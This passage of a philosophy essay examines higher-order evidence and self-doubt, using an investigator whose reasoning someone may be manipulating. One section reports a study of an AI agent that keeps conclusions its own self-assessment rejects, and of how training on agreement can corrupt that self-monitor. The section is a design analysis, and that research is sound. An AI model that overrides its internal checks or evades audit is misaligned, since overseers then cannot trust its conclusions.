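People who follow a rule of deferring to credible warnings could be warned against the rule itself. Christensen's example is Connie, who defers to the majority of experts when they disagree with her. Because most of them reject a theory she favours, called internalism, she comes to think it is probably false. Then she learns that most experts also reject her rule of deferring and think a rational person relies on her own judgment of the arguments. If she defers to them about this too, she should apparently go back to her old confidence in internalism, so her rule seems to require her both to lower her confidence and to raise it again.

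Elga answers by exempting the rule from doubt. He draws on an older argument that our most basic ways of forming beliefs must recommend themselves, because a method that sometimes recommended a rival could give contradictory instructions. On this view, Connie should keep believing in deference no matter how many experts reject it. The exemption removes the contradiction, but it requires her to be stubborn about one of the most disputed principles in the debate.

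Christensen says Connie may doubt the rule but should keep following it. The rule required her to lower her confidence in internalism and in the rule itself, but not to act on whatever theory of rationality she came to believe. She ends up akratic, but her position makes sense to her, as Dara's does to Dara. She now thinks it is irrational to defer to experts, but still thinks the experts are more likely than she is to be right about internalism.

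The two answers differ if a controller attacks the investigator's rule instead of her case. Suppose he gradually persuades her that a serious investigator never changes her mind because of gossip. On Elga's view, she should have resisted the persuasion. On Christensen's, she may reasonably have given in, but she should still take her colleague's warning into account. Few people keep following a rule after they have stopped believing in it, so the controller might succeed in practice even if Christensen is right.

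### Reasoning as an instrument

Calibration treats a person's judgment much like a thermometer. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines how far this comparison can go. Suppose an instrument can only read "yes" or "no", and reads correctly with probability r whichever answer is true. After it reads "yes", Bayes' rule gives:

P(yes) = prior × r ÷ [prior × r + (1 − prior) × (1 − r)]

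If the instrument does no better than chance, r is 0.5 and the answer is the prior. Someone who was 80 percent confident before using the instrument should go back to 80 percent. Aisha should drop to 50 percent only if she started there. The investigator started with three suspects, so if she learned that her judgment was no better than chance, she should go back to one in three.

The same holds if a controller has rigged the instrument so that it always reads "treasurer". If he is protecting the real thief by steering her toward innocent people, r is below 0.5 and her confidence should fall below her prior. With two equally likely suspects and an r of 0.2, she should be 20 percent confident that the person she accused is guilty.

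The comparison appeals to Schoenfield because the usual account of the pilot conflicts with Bayes' rule. Before take-off, a rational pilot would think it very likely that she had enough fuel if her gauges later gave these readings. She would also think that the state of her brain at altitude would not affect what the readings meant. If she later applies Bayes' rule to those beliefs, she will ignore the warning. Before take-off, she would even expect to be more accurate if she ignored it.

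The conflict seems to disappear if the pilot treats her reasoning as an instrument. Before doing the calculation, she is 50 percent confident that the readings support "enough fuel". Her judgment after the calculation is the instrument's output, and it makes her more confident. When she learns about hypoxia, that output loses its value as evidence and she returns to 50 percent, as she would if she learned that a thermometer was broken.

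But Schoenfield argues that this account defeats itself. If the pilot should start out undecided about what the readings support, then the readings alone should leave her undecided about the fuel, so they do not support "enough fuel", although the story said they did. It doesn't help to say that the readings support it only together with her judgment, because her judgment was that they support it by themselves, and she would now have to think that false. The account can't consistently treat rationality both as what the instrument measures and as the rules for using the instrument.

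Schoenfield suggests having the instrument measure something else. She distinguishes the confidence a person would express at once from the confidence she would reach after careful thought. In forming her quick opinion, the pilot can defer to her careful opinion as she would to an expert's, and stop deferring when she learns that she is thinking carefully without enough oxygen. This doesn't require her to be uncertain about rationality itself. Schoenfield offers this only as a sketch, but it suits the investigator, who mainly wants to know how often conclusions like hers turn out to be true.

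### When self-criticism should not have the last word

Lasonen-Aarnio holds that Aisha may be justified in believing she has enough fuel, but that something is still wrong with Aisha if she keeps believing it after the warning. Her reason is that people who habitually keep their beliefs whatever the warning will keep many false ones, since credible warnings are usually right. People who habitually give up their beliefs when they get such a warning will do better overall. It would be best to give up a belief only when the warning is accurate, but she thinks humans can't normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to an error they had failed to notice.

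This is a good argument for deferring as a policy, but it depends on who gives the warnings. If controllers learned that people drop any conclusion they are warned about, the controllers would plant more warnings, and warnings would be right less often.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, questions the other assumption, that no one can tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. In his example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw, but a reliable evaluator warns it that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that keeping it may show skill if the process that decides which conclusions to keep uses information that the self-assessing part cannot access.

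Agolli mentions some evidence that information can be divided in this way. In one experiment, a simple program that read a language model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored only 0.74. Other researchers found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will change an answer when it gets contrary advice. But these experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and Agolli does not claim that any current system fits his description. People who failed to report a switched photograph still had widened pupils, which suggests that humans may also have information about interference that they do not report, though nobody has shown that it helps them keep sound conclusions.

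In Agolli's example, an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and gets a warning about each, and nine in ten of the warnings are right. So 900 conclusions rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and giving one up scores nothing. An agent that always defers to the warnings gives up every conclusion and scores 0, while one that never defers keeps them all and scores −800.

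The agent now has an internal signal that is present for 95 percent of the well-founded conclusions and 5 percent of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones and scores 50, which is better than deferring. The self-assessment has no access to this signal. It uses its own cue, such as a fallible check of one inference, and approves a conclusion if and only if that cue is present.

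| Signal | Self-assessment's cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Kept and approved |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Kept but rejected |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Given up but approved |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Given up and rejected |

Giving the self-assessment a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The veto makes a difference only to the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. Most of its correct judgments are rejections of bad conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway.

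The result depends heavily on the numbers. With warnings this accurate, following the signal beats deferring only if the signal is more than nine times as common among good conclusions as among bad ones. In the example it is 19 times as common. If it were present for 80 percent of good conclusions and 20 percent of bad ones, following it would score −100. The penalty for mistakes matters even more. If the penalty for keeping a bad conclusion were more than about 1.3 points, the 101 disputed conclusions would not be worth keeping. If it were five points, following the signal would score −130, while obeying the veto would score 33.

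Planted warnings would strengthen the case against automatically deferring to warnings. If controllers aimed so many false warnings at sound conclusions that warnings were right only half the time, an agent following the signal would keep 475 good conclusions and 25 bad ones, for a score of 450. But if a controller instead tampered with the signal so that it appeared for 20 percent of the original 900 bad conclusions rather than 5 percent, following it would score −85. The investigator may have a stubborn feeling that her case is sound, but she would need an independent record of how often that feeling had been right, and a controller could have strengthened the feeling since the record was made.

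Agolli shows why it is risky to reward an agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, and let training decide which of them changes. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, with 100 well-founded conclusions in each. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, but 95 of these are well-founded in the first group and only 45 in the second. If the agent learns to drop whatever it criticises, its score falls from 50 to 0 in the first group and rises from −50 to 0 in the second. If the self-assessment learns to approve whatever the agent keeps, it gets a net 50 more conclusions right in the first group and a net 50 more wrong in the second. The amount of disagreement is the same in both groups, so the designer can't tell from a reward for agreement which change would be an improvement.

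Agolli proposes an alternative, *Comparative Authority*, in which criticism should lead the agent to examine a conclusion but not automatically withdraw it. The self-assessment should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that giving it this power would improve the agent's choices among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. He also wants the self-assessment to have access to the signal, as long as it keeps its own checks and can still give a different result.

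In his example, criticism is useful even when it shouldn't overturn a conclusion. Suppose the agent reports each conclusion it has kept, with the same points at stake, and can give up 0.2 points to have one checked and suppress it if it is bad. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, and checking them first would earn 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2, because they are so rarely wrong. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions but has them checked before reporting them.

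After her colleague's warning, it seems sensible for the investigator to go on thinking that the treasurer is probably guilty, but to tell the board that someone has questioned her work and have an auditor review the case before anyone accuses him. A false accusation does far more harm than a mistaken belief she doesn't act on, so she may need to put off acting even if she has good reason to keep her belief. Someone trying to control her reasoning would also gain less from planting a warning, since an audit could confirm a sound case.

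### Expecting to be impaired

People sometimes know about an impairment in advance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection* about how to treat one's own future opinions:

P(q, given that I will later believe q to degree x) = x

If someone knows she will be 80 percent confident of rain after reading tomorrow's forecast, she should be 80 percent confident now. This makes sense when her later self will know everything she knows today and more.

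Reflection, the principle that a person should adopt now the beliefs she expects to hold later, fails when she expects to reason badly. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would entrance him and make him want to steer toward them. That gave him no reason to want this beforehand, and he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Similarly, suppose an investigator learns that a drug in tonight's tea will make her 99 percent sure that a bookkeeper took some missing money. Reflection would require her to be 99 percent sure already, although the drug's effect is no evidence about the bookkeeper. She should discount her future confidence, just as Independence requires her to discount a conclusion she may already have reached under someone's influence.

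Sherrilyn Roush's *recalibration* gives a more general way to do this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in detail. It begins with how often a person is right at each level of confidence. Suppose that witnesses to violent crimes who are 95 percent sure of an identification are right 70 percent of the time, and that those who are 60 percent sure are right 65 percent of the time. A witness who knows this should move from 95 to 70, or from 60 up to 65. In symbols:

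P(q, given that I believe q to degree x, and that q has objective probability y when I do) = y

Roush derives the rule from two widely accepted ideas, that confidence should obey the laws of probability and that it should match what one believes the objective probabilities are. The original evidence matters more under her rule than under White's, because the witness's initial confidence determines which correction applies. Her rule also explains how a warning could reasonably make someone more confident, if she learned from it that she tends to be too cautious.

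The investigator will have difficulty finding figures for how reliable she is in this case. Her record on old cases would show how reliable she is when nobody interferes, but a controller might have interfered only with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that misleading warnings should be outweighed in the long run, provided that the world isn't systematically deceptive, but a controller could systematically deceive her about her part of it.

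Ulysses made his plans before he heard the Sirens' song. The investigator can't go back to the first week, but she can still write down what she will believe if the auditor agrees with her and what she will believe if he doesn't, and give the paper to her colleague before the auditor answers. If someone is already steering her, he may influence what she writes, so she should ask her colleague whether the plan seems reasonable. She should also consider what harm the precaution would do if the warning were false. Ulysses would have lost only an afternoon if the Sirens had been a rumour, but a thief may keep his job if she drops a sound case because of a false warning.

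## Whether one can consistently believe that one's own reasoning is subverted

After her colleague's warning, the investigator may decide that someone has subverted her reasoning. She would then be relying on her judgment to conclude that it is unreliable. Whether she can do this consistently depends on how much of her judgment she distrusts. She can easily believe that she tends to misread dates. It is harder for her to believe that her current view of the treasurer is wrong, and harder still to believe that none of her reasoning is any good.

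### Believing that one is wrong

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a person an *anti-expert* about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or does not believe it and it is true. Someone else's anti-expertise can be useful. If a board knows that its investigator always accuses the wrong one of two suspects, it can conclude that the other suspect is guilty.

The investigator cannot use her own anti-expertise in this way. Suppose she believes that the treasurer is guilty and knows that she believes it. If she also thinks she is an anti-expert about his guilt, her beliefs imply that he is innocent, which contradicts her belief that he is guilty. Now suppose she doesn't believe he is guilty, and knows that she doesn't. If she thinks she is an anti-expert, her beliefs imply that he is guilty, and once she concludes this, she does believe it. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains,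 a consistent person who knows what she believes cannot believe that she is an anti-expert.

A milder doubt has the same problem. Say that a person is badly wrong about a claim if she is more than 99 percent confident of it and it is false, or less than 1 percent confident of it and it is true. Suppose the investigator knows that she is 99.5 percent confident that the treasurer is guilty. She is then badly wrong if and only if he is innocent, so she must give being badly wrong the same probability she gives his innocence, 0.5 percent. To give it more than 5 percent, she would have to be less than 95 percent confident of his guilt.

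She need not know her own mind perfectly. If she allowed a 1 percent chance that she was secretly almost sure of his innocence, she could still assign a probability of at most 1.5 percent to being badly wrong.

The investigator can consistently think that investigators in her position are badly wrong one time in ten. But if she thinks this and regards herself as a typical case, she cannot consistently stay 99.5 percent confident in her conclusion. She can also consistently suspect that a controller will mislead her whenever she becomes sure of something. If she is 50 percent confident that the treasurer is guilty, she is not badly wrong either way, and she can believe that any answer she later becomes sure of will be false.

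Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about a person's faculties. She may learn that they are unreliable, meaning that they don't track the truth well, or that they are anti-reliable, meaning that they tend to produce false beliefs. They argue that if she gets evidence that she is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs about a subject are anti-reliable, she should change her mind about the subject in question. She can then conclude that she *was* an anti-expert without believing that she still is one.

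They also discuss a man whose memory is getting worse. He thinks a student is called Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. If he has already allowed for his poor memory, and is 90 percent confident instead of 99, the new evidence will affect him much more. Suppose he was twenty times as likely to hear "Kate" if her name was not Sarah as if it was. If he started at 99 percent, his confidence would drop to 83 percent, but if he started at 90, it would drop to 31.

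Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, objects that this doesn't explain how the reasoner's confidence fell from 99 percent to 90. If he gives no weight to the possibility that his memory is unreliable now, he has no reason to lower his confidence. If he thinks only that it used to be unreliable, he has no reason to change what he believes today. Roush concludes that the reasoner has three bad options: changing his belief for a reason that makes him incoherent, changing it for no reason, or ignoring the evidence.

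This objection can be answered when the faulty reasoning is in the past. If the investigator learns that a drug distorted her judgment when she formed a belief last week, she has a good reason to drop the belief, and she can do so without thinking that her judgment is faulty now. This answer fails if the drug is still working, because her new opinion is as suspect as the old one.

Roush's own approach, recalibration, works better when the interference is ongoing. The investigator might be 95 percent confident that the treasurer is guilty, and also think it more likely than not that the conclusions she holds with that much confidence are true only 70 percent of the time. These two attitudes are coherent as long as she is not certain of these facts about herself, and the second gives her a reason to become less confident. Similarly, a doctor who has not slept for 36 hours can be confident of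 a diagnosis while believing that a perfectly rational doctor with the same evidence would be less confident.

*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) describes cases in which real people become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. This is compatible with Sorensen's proof, which covers only people who are consistent and know what they believe. An investigator who keeps jumping to conclusions might do better by telling herself that her first suspect is always innocent, even if a perfectly consistent person could not believe this while still blaming that suspect.

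### Hume's shrinking confidence

Even a small self-doubt might grow if the investigator also has to doubt her estimate of how reliable she is. David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that this should destroy all belief. He began with the fact that people make mistakes even when applying the infallible rules of arithmetic, which is why merchants set out long accounts in a way that helps expose errors and do not simply trust their clerks to add correctly. Anyone who finishes a long calculation should therefore consider how often she gets such things right, and adjust her confidence. But she made that second judgment with the same fallible mind, so she needs a third to correct it, and so on forever. Hume thought that each correction would lower her confidence, and that "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated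 *in infinitum*".

The usual way to put this into numbers is to multiply her confidence at each stage. If she is 90 percent sure of her answer, 90 percent sure of her judgment about that, and 90 percent sure at every later stage, the product is 35 percent after ten stages and approaches zero as more are added.

Charles Peirce and W. V. Quine both noticed that such a product need not approach zero. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89. But this requires her to be much surer of each judgment than of the one before it, and Hume gives no sign of having this case in mind.

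Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, find a more basic mistake in the multiplication. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds up the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. Call the claim that this is correct A. He also believes B, that the probability of A is at least 75 percent. Even if B is false, A could be true, since he might have made two mistakes that cancelled out. His confidence in A should therefore allow for both possibilities:

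P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

Multiplying his confidence at each stage leaves out the chance that A is true even if B is false. Suppose he thinks A is 90 percent likely if B is true and 50 percent likely if B is false. If he is certain of B, he should be 90 percent confident of A. If he is only 90 percent confident of B, his confidence in A should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 86 percent. Applying the same figures to his doubts about B, and then to his doubts about those doubts, lowers the result further, but never below five sixths, or about 83.3 percent.

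| Number of stages | Multiplying by 0.9 | Full formula, with 0.9 and 0.5 | Full formula, with 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 83.5% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| No limit | 0 | 83.3% | 60% |

In the last column, Maurice starts by thinking that his latest judgment about his reliability is as likely to be false as true, and further reflection makes him more confident. In both columns that use the full formula, each new doubt has less effect than the one before. In the first of them, the second stage lowers his confidence by 4 percentage points and the third by 1.6.

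Scholars disagree about what Hume thought would disappear. Kevin Meeker thinks it was the justification for the belief. David Owen and Don Garrett think it was the force and liveliness that, for Hume, make an idea a belief. Owen points out that if the probability of A fell to zero, Maurice should become certain that A was false, which is not a skeptical conclusion. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that neither reading fits well with a probability that settles at 83 percent, and that only the effect of further doubts goes to zero. This is a good objection to Meeker, but Owen and Garrett deny that Hume was doing formal probability.

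Hume's explanation of why people keep their beliefs despite the argument fits Owen and Garrett's reading. He says that after the first couple of corrections the mind strains, the ideas become faint, and the argument loses its influence on belief. He claims that nobody can find an error in the argument and that nobody sincerely accepts its conclusion. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, notes that the argument is missing from Hume's later work and suggests that Hume came to see that it fails.

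Doubting her doubts will not by itself reduce the investigator's confidence to zero. But if a controller has made her overrate her judgment at every stage, her confidence will settle at the wrong level.

### From doubting perception to doubting reason

Hume also discussed a quick way to dismiss someone who doubts all reasoning. If the skeptic's arguments are good, then some reasoning is good, and if they are bad, we can ignore them. Hume thought this was too quick. He compared reason to a queen whose enemy has to rely on her authority to argue against her. As the skeptic's arguments weaken the authority of reason, they also weaken themselves, until neither has any force left.

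Wright agrees that embarrassing a skeptic in debate is not enough. Someone who reaches an absurd conclusion herself, by steps that all seem sound, still needs to know which step was wrong, even after learning that the conclusion defeats itself. In his 1991 paper, Wright tries to show that the usual argument against trusting perception must go wrong somewhere, because a parallel argument against reasoning contradicts its own premises.

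Wright frames the argument in terms of *warrant*. Roughly, a belief has warrant if its holder has good enough reason for it and nothing about how she formed it would lead a fully informed observer to disregard it. A warranted belief can be false, but a belief that came from a dream has no warrant, however sensible it seemed. He uses warrant rather than knowledge because he thinks people could accept having no strict knowledge of the world, but not having beliefs that are no better than guesses.

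The skeptic relies on Wright's rule about measuring the skirting board, which Wright calls the *Proper Execution Principle*: a procedure gives a person no more warrant for a belief than she independently has for thinking that she carried it out properly. Suppose the investigator pinches herself to find out whether she is dreaming. The pinch is evidence only if she really pinched herself rather than dreamed it. So she would already need warrant for believing that she was awake, and every other test has the same problem.

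Wright's version of the skeptical argument then runs as follows:

1. The investigator has no warrant for believing that she is not dreaming.
2. She has warrant for believing that if perception is giving her warrant for anything at the moment, she is not dreaming.
3. Suppose perception gives her warrant for believing that there is a ledger on her desk.
4. Then she also has warrant for believing that she has this warrant.
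5. By steps 2 and 4, she has warrant for believing that she is not dreaming.
6. This contradicts step 1, so perception gives her no warrant for believing that the ledger is there.

Step 2 seems safe because perceiving something and dreaming it require different causes. Step 4 uses a rule Wright calls *Iterativity*, that anyone who has warrant for a belief can also have warrant for believing that they have that warrant. Step 5 assumes that warrant carries over to whatever follows from warranted beliefs. The ledger could be replaced by anything she might see or hear, so if the argument works, perception never gives her warrant for anything.

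Wright then asks what would happen if dreaming excluded reasoning as it excludes perception. The skeptic could replace "perception" with "reasoning" throughout and conclude that reasoning never gives her warrant for anything. But she needs reasoning to learn that dreaming excludes reasoning and to work out what follows. The conclusion therefore takes away the warrant that step 2 gave her, and steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

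Wright himself points out the flaw in this first attempt, which is that dreamers often reason badly, but nothing about dreaming prevents them from reasoning well. He adds that if people thought it did, they would answer "I might be dreaming" by saying that a dreaming speaker couldn't work out what followed, and people don't usually respond that way. Ludwig Wittgenstein did respond much like this. He called the argument senseless because, if he was dreaming, he was also dreaming the remark and dreaming that its words meant anything. But as *Wittgenstein on “I may be dreaming”* notes, this comes from drafts that he did not live to edit.

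To repair the argument, Wright replaces dreaming with maundering, a state that feels like clear thought but by definition lacks the causes of real perception and reasoning. The Proper Execution Principle still applies, since a maunderer who tried to check her thinking would only maunder through the check. Step 2 now holds for reasoning too, because maundering excludes reasoning by definition. The contradiction follows, so the principle cannot have established step 1 for maundering. Since the case for step 1 is the same for dreaming, Wright concludes that the principle cannot have established step 1 for dreaming either.

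The skeptic's case for step 1 therefore fails, but step 1 could still be true. The skeptic could instead claim that nobody has warrant for rejecting step 1, which would be almost as bad. Wright answers that this claim needs support too, because "any fool can derive unpalatable consequences from wholly unmotivated premisses". To support it, the skeptic would have to explain why the Proper Execution Principle works against dreaming but not against maundering, and Wright doubts that anyone can.

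He admits that he has not shown that anyone has warrant for believing she is awake. He suspects that people have this warrant without earning it. Philosophers now call this kind of unearned warrant *entitlement*.

### Whether reason can testify against itself

Tymoczko and Vogel (1992), in *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, reply that the contradiction is not a problem for someone who already distrusts reasoning. Such a skeptic does not have to believe step 2. People who trust reasoning believe it, and the skeptic only shows what follows from their beliefs. Similarly, an auditor can use a company's ledger to show that its accounts do not balance without believing any of its entries.

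They also argue that Wright may have blamed the wrong part of the argument, because his rules about warrant lead to a contradiction even without dreams or maundering. The contradiction comes from the statement "I do not have warrant for this statement." Suppose the investigator has warrant for it. By Iterativity, she has warrant for believing that she has this warrant. But the statement means that she has no such warrant, so she also has warrant for believing that. Wright does not allow warrant for two contradictory beliefs, so she cannot have warrant for the statement. This makes the statement true, and she has just proved it by logic. On Wright's rules, she has warrant for whatever logic can prove, so she has warrant for the statement after all.

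Logicians have several ways to avoid paradoxes like this one, such as dividing warrant into levels. But Tymoczko and Vogel warn that these methods may also make the argument from maundering impossible to state.

Their last objection is a different argument from dreaming that does not use Iterativity. They suppose that John Major believes the composer Berlioz was French. If Berlioz was French, Major is not falsely dreaming that he was. So if Major has no warrant for denying that he is falsely dreaming it, he has no warrant for believing that Berlioz was French. This argument does not depend on how dreaming affects reasoning, so Wright's parallel does not apply to it.

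This seems to be the strongest objection to Wright's claim to have captured every argument of this kind. But nobody can falsely dream that two and three make five, so the new argument cannot be used against arithmetic. The objection therefore matters less to someone who fears that a controller has subverted her reasoning.

O'Hara (1993), in *Sceptical Overkill*, thinks that a skeptic could use Wright's contradiction to reach an even worse conclusion. The investigator has warrant for step 2 only if she is capable of reasoning, so Wright can assume only that if she is not maundering, she has this warrant. If step 1 is true and she is not maundering, then she has warrant for step 2 and the contradiction follows. So if step 1 is true, she must be maundering. The same reasoning applies to everyone at every moment, so the skeptic can conclude that nobody has ever reasoned competently about anything.

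O'Hara credits Wright with suggesting the reply that nobody could have warrant for both premises of this new argument. If the investigator is maundering, she has no warrant for anything. If she is not, and has warrant for both premises, she can infer that she is maundering. But because she reached this conclusion by reasoning, she also has warrant for believing that she is not maundering, and she cannot have warrant for both beliefs. O'Hara accepts that the argument therefore cannot convince anyone. He adds that a skeptic would expect this, since if everyone is maundering, nobody has warrant for believing that everyone is.

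Pritchard (2001), in *Scepticism and dreaming*, also rejects Wright's solution. He argues that even by Wright's own standards it is unclear whether there was a skeptical argument to defeat, and that if there was one, Wright has not answered it adequately. Tymoczko and Vogel give one reason to worry about Wright's standards. Suppose someone has seen many green emeralds and expects the next one to be green. An observer who knew about those emeralds would expect the same, and would learn nothing more from hearing what she expects. On one reading of Wright's definition, her reasonable belief would therefore have no warrant.

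### Doubting long arguments

Wright needed a state that excludes reasoning by definition. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard gets a similar conflict from the much more ordinary fact that people cannot keep every step of a long argument in mind at once. She wants to persuade someone who already doubts the external world, using only premises that person could accept.

Her skeptic begins with the familiar point that everything would appear the same to a brain in a vat. If being one is initially at least as believable as living a normal life, people have no reason to think they are not brains in vats. They are therefore not justified in believing anything that implies they are not, such as that they have hands.

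The same reasoning applies to the past. Rinard imagines that the brain's makers want to give it the experience of a normal life but can run it for only one minute, so they supply it with false memories. People's evidence about the past comes from what they seem to remember, and this brain would seem to remember the same things they do. Anyone who accepts the argument about the external world should accept this one too.

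Doubt about the past then leads to doubt about reasoning. Rinard calls reasoning *complex* if a person cannot consciously grasp all its steps, and how they fit together, at once. By the time the investigator finishes a complex argument, she has only an apparent memory of having gone through the earlier steps. If she is not justified in trusting her memory, she is not justified in believing the conclusion.

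But the argument for this is itself complex, and when the skeptic reaches the end, she can tell that she does not have all of it in mind. Either she believes the conclusion because of a complex argument, which she now thinks cannot justify it, or she believes it without any argument, which would be unreasonable for such a surprising claim. Either way, she believes something she thinks she should not believe. Rinard holds that this form of epistemic akrasia is never rational, so it is not rational to accept the doubt about the external world that leads to it.

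Someone might object to the step from memory to reasoning on the grounds that a person who competently deduces something from what she knows thereby knows it too, whatever she can remember afterwards. Rinard answers with the case of Candace, who works through a long argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that causes false memories. Since she no longer has the steps in mind, it seems unreasonable for her to stay sure of the conclusion. Some philosophers would say that she can reasonably stay sure if her reasoning was in fact reliable. But they would say the same about reliable senses and memories, so they would not have accepted the earlier doubts. The step therefore looks fairly secure against Rinard's intended opponent.

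Her claim that the argument is complex is harder to assess. The argument can be summarised in a few lines, but seeing why each step is plausible takes longer. Writing it down would not help the skeptic, because she cannot trust what is on the paper. But a person with a much better working memory could take in the whole argument at once and perhaps accept it without conflict. If the investigator knew that an improved version of herself would be a skeptic, it might seem that she should become one too.

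Rinard replies that people should not copy every belief an improved self would have. For example, the improved self would believe that someone with an improved memory exists, which the investigator has no reason to believe. Copying the improved self's skepticism would also create a conflict in the investigator that the improved self avoids. This explains why an ordinary person should not adopt that skepticism, but it is still uncomfortable that her limited memory protects her from it when nobody has found a mistake in the skeptic's premises.

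Philosophers who defend epistemic akrasia will reject Rinard's claim that it is never rational. Dara, the student who ate his sandwich while thinking it irrational to believe that it was safe, looks like a counterexample. But Rinard could make an exception for Dara and keep most of her argument, because he had reason to think that beliefs like his are nearly always true. Her skeptic has no such reason to trust the conclusions of complex arguments, since that reason would have to come from memories of how earlier arguments turned out.

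Rinard's argument is weakest when she tries to show that people should reject skepticism, not merely refrain from accepting it. Someone might find the skeptic's premises too convincing to deny and the conclusion too absurd to accept, and so suspend judgment. Rinard replies that this person should also suspend judgment about whether complex arguments can justify anything, even though their reason for suspending judgment was itself a complex argument. They could avoid this conflict by suspending judgment about whether they should suspend judgment. Rinard thinks this is irrational too, mainly because it would be simpler if belief and suspended judgment followed the same rules.

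That is a weak reason, because although believing something while thinking that one should not is a conflict, someone who is unsure whether she ought to be unsure may only be deeply confused. Rinard adds that this person could not appeal to the complex reasoning that made her suspend judgment. If she saw her hands and felt inclined to believe they exist, she would have no reason to resist. This suggests that her position would be hard to maintain, but not that it is irrational.

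Rinard also has to assume that some attitude toward skepticism is rational. She argues that rationality is supposed to guide people, and that it could not do so if it ruled out belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. Christensen's view of the pilot suggests instead that every option may break some requirement of rationality, with one still better than the others. Suspending judgment might be the best option here. If so, Rinard has given the skeptic a good reason not to accept skepticism, but has not shown that the skeptic must think it false.

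### When a self-defeating doubt is true

O'Hara distinguishes between showing that a position defeats itself and showing that it is false. A person cannot have good grounds for believing that she is incapable of reasoning, since having them would require some reasoning. But this does not show that she can reason. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot have good grounds for believing that he is unconscious, even though he is.

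O'Hara thinks an objection by Anthony Brueckner comes closer to showing that the skeptic is wrong. Brueckner asks why the investigator would need warrant for believing that she is awake *before* she has warrant for believing that she pinched herself. She might get both at the same moment, in which case the Proper Execution Principle doesn't support step 1. O'Hara replies that a determined skeptic would grant only that the investigator pinched herself *if* she is not maundering. The skeptic can attach the same condition to anything else she concludes, including anything she learns from Wright.

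For the same reason, finding Wright's argument convincing is no evidence that one is not maundering. A controller who can make someone feel that she has followed Euclid's proof can also make her feel that she has followed Wright's argument. Likewise, if she were a brain that had existed for only a minute, reading Rinard's argument would not change that.

These arguments show that the investigator cannot use her own reasoning to establish that all of it is worthless, even if a controller may be subverting it. But she can consistently conclude that someone made her dislike the treasurer, or that her memories of March are false, because she may still have enough sound reasoning left to support these narrower conclusions.

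The source of her suspicion also matters. It came from her colleague's warning, which she can hold in mind all at once. If she had instead pieced together four months of clues and come to suspect that she could trust neither her memory nor her judgment over that time, she would be much closer to the position of Rinard's skeptic.

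## Evidence that discredits its own source

Suppose the colleague never warned the investigator, but in the fourth month she opens a folder from the charity's office and finds an unsigned memo that sets out a plan to steer her toward the treasurer. If the memo is genuine, she has little reason to trust what she has found in the past four months, including the memo. But if she dismisses the memo for that reason, she seems to have no grounds left for distrusting her findings, which still include the memo.

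Philosophers have examined this kind of loop most closely in an example from cosmology, which involves chance and no controller.

### Boltzmann brains

All the air in a room could gather in one corner by chance, though this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. In a universe that lasts long enough, even very improbable arrangements turn up, including a working brain with memories of a life it never had. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our whole region of the universe might be a chance departure from disorder. Small departures are far more common than large ones, so lone brains should form much more often than planets full of people.

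The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, says that the Boltzmann brain problem arises only if the universe lasts much longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years. The leading model of cosmology arguably predicts that it will, and that it will always keep a faint warmth in which these brains can form by chance. If so, even among minds with exactly the experiences and apparent memories of some living person, nearly all will be Boltzmann brains. She cannot settle whether she is one by making another observation, such as checking that radiation from the Big Bang still reaches her telescope, because nearly all the minds that seem to remember making that check would also be Boltzmann brains.

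Her evidence for the theory comes from telescopes, journals and her memory of reading them. A Boltzmann brain has never used a telescope or read a journal. If she concludes that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, she must also conclude that her evidence for this is random. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, because "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

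The investigator's memo creates the same loop. But while chance is as likely to fill a brain with nonsense as with memories of cosmology, a controller chooses what the investigator sees and would normally keep such a memo from her.

### Ruling the theory out in advance

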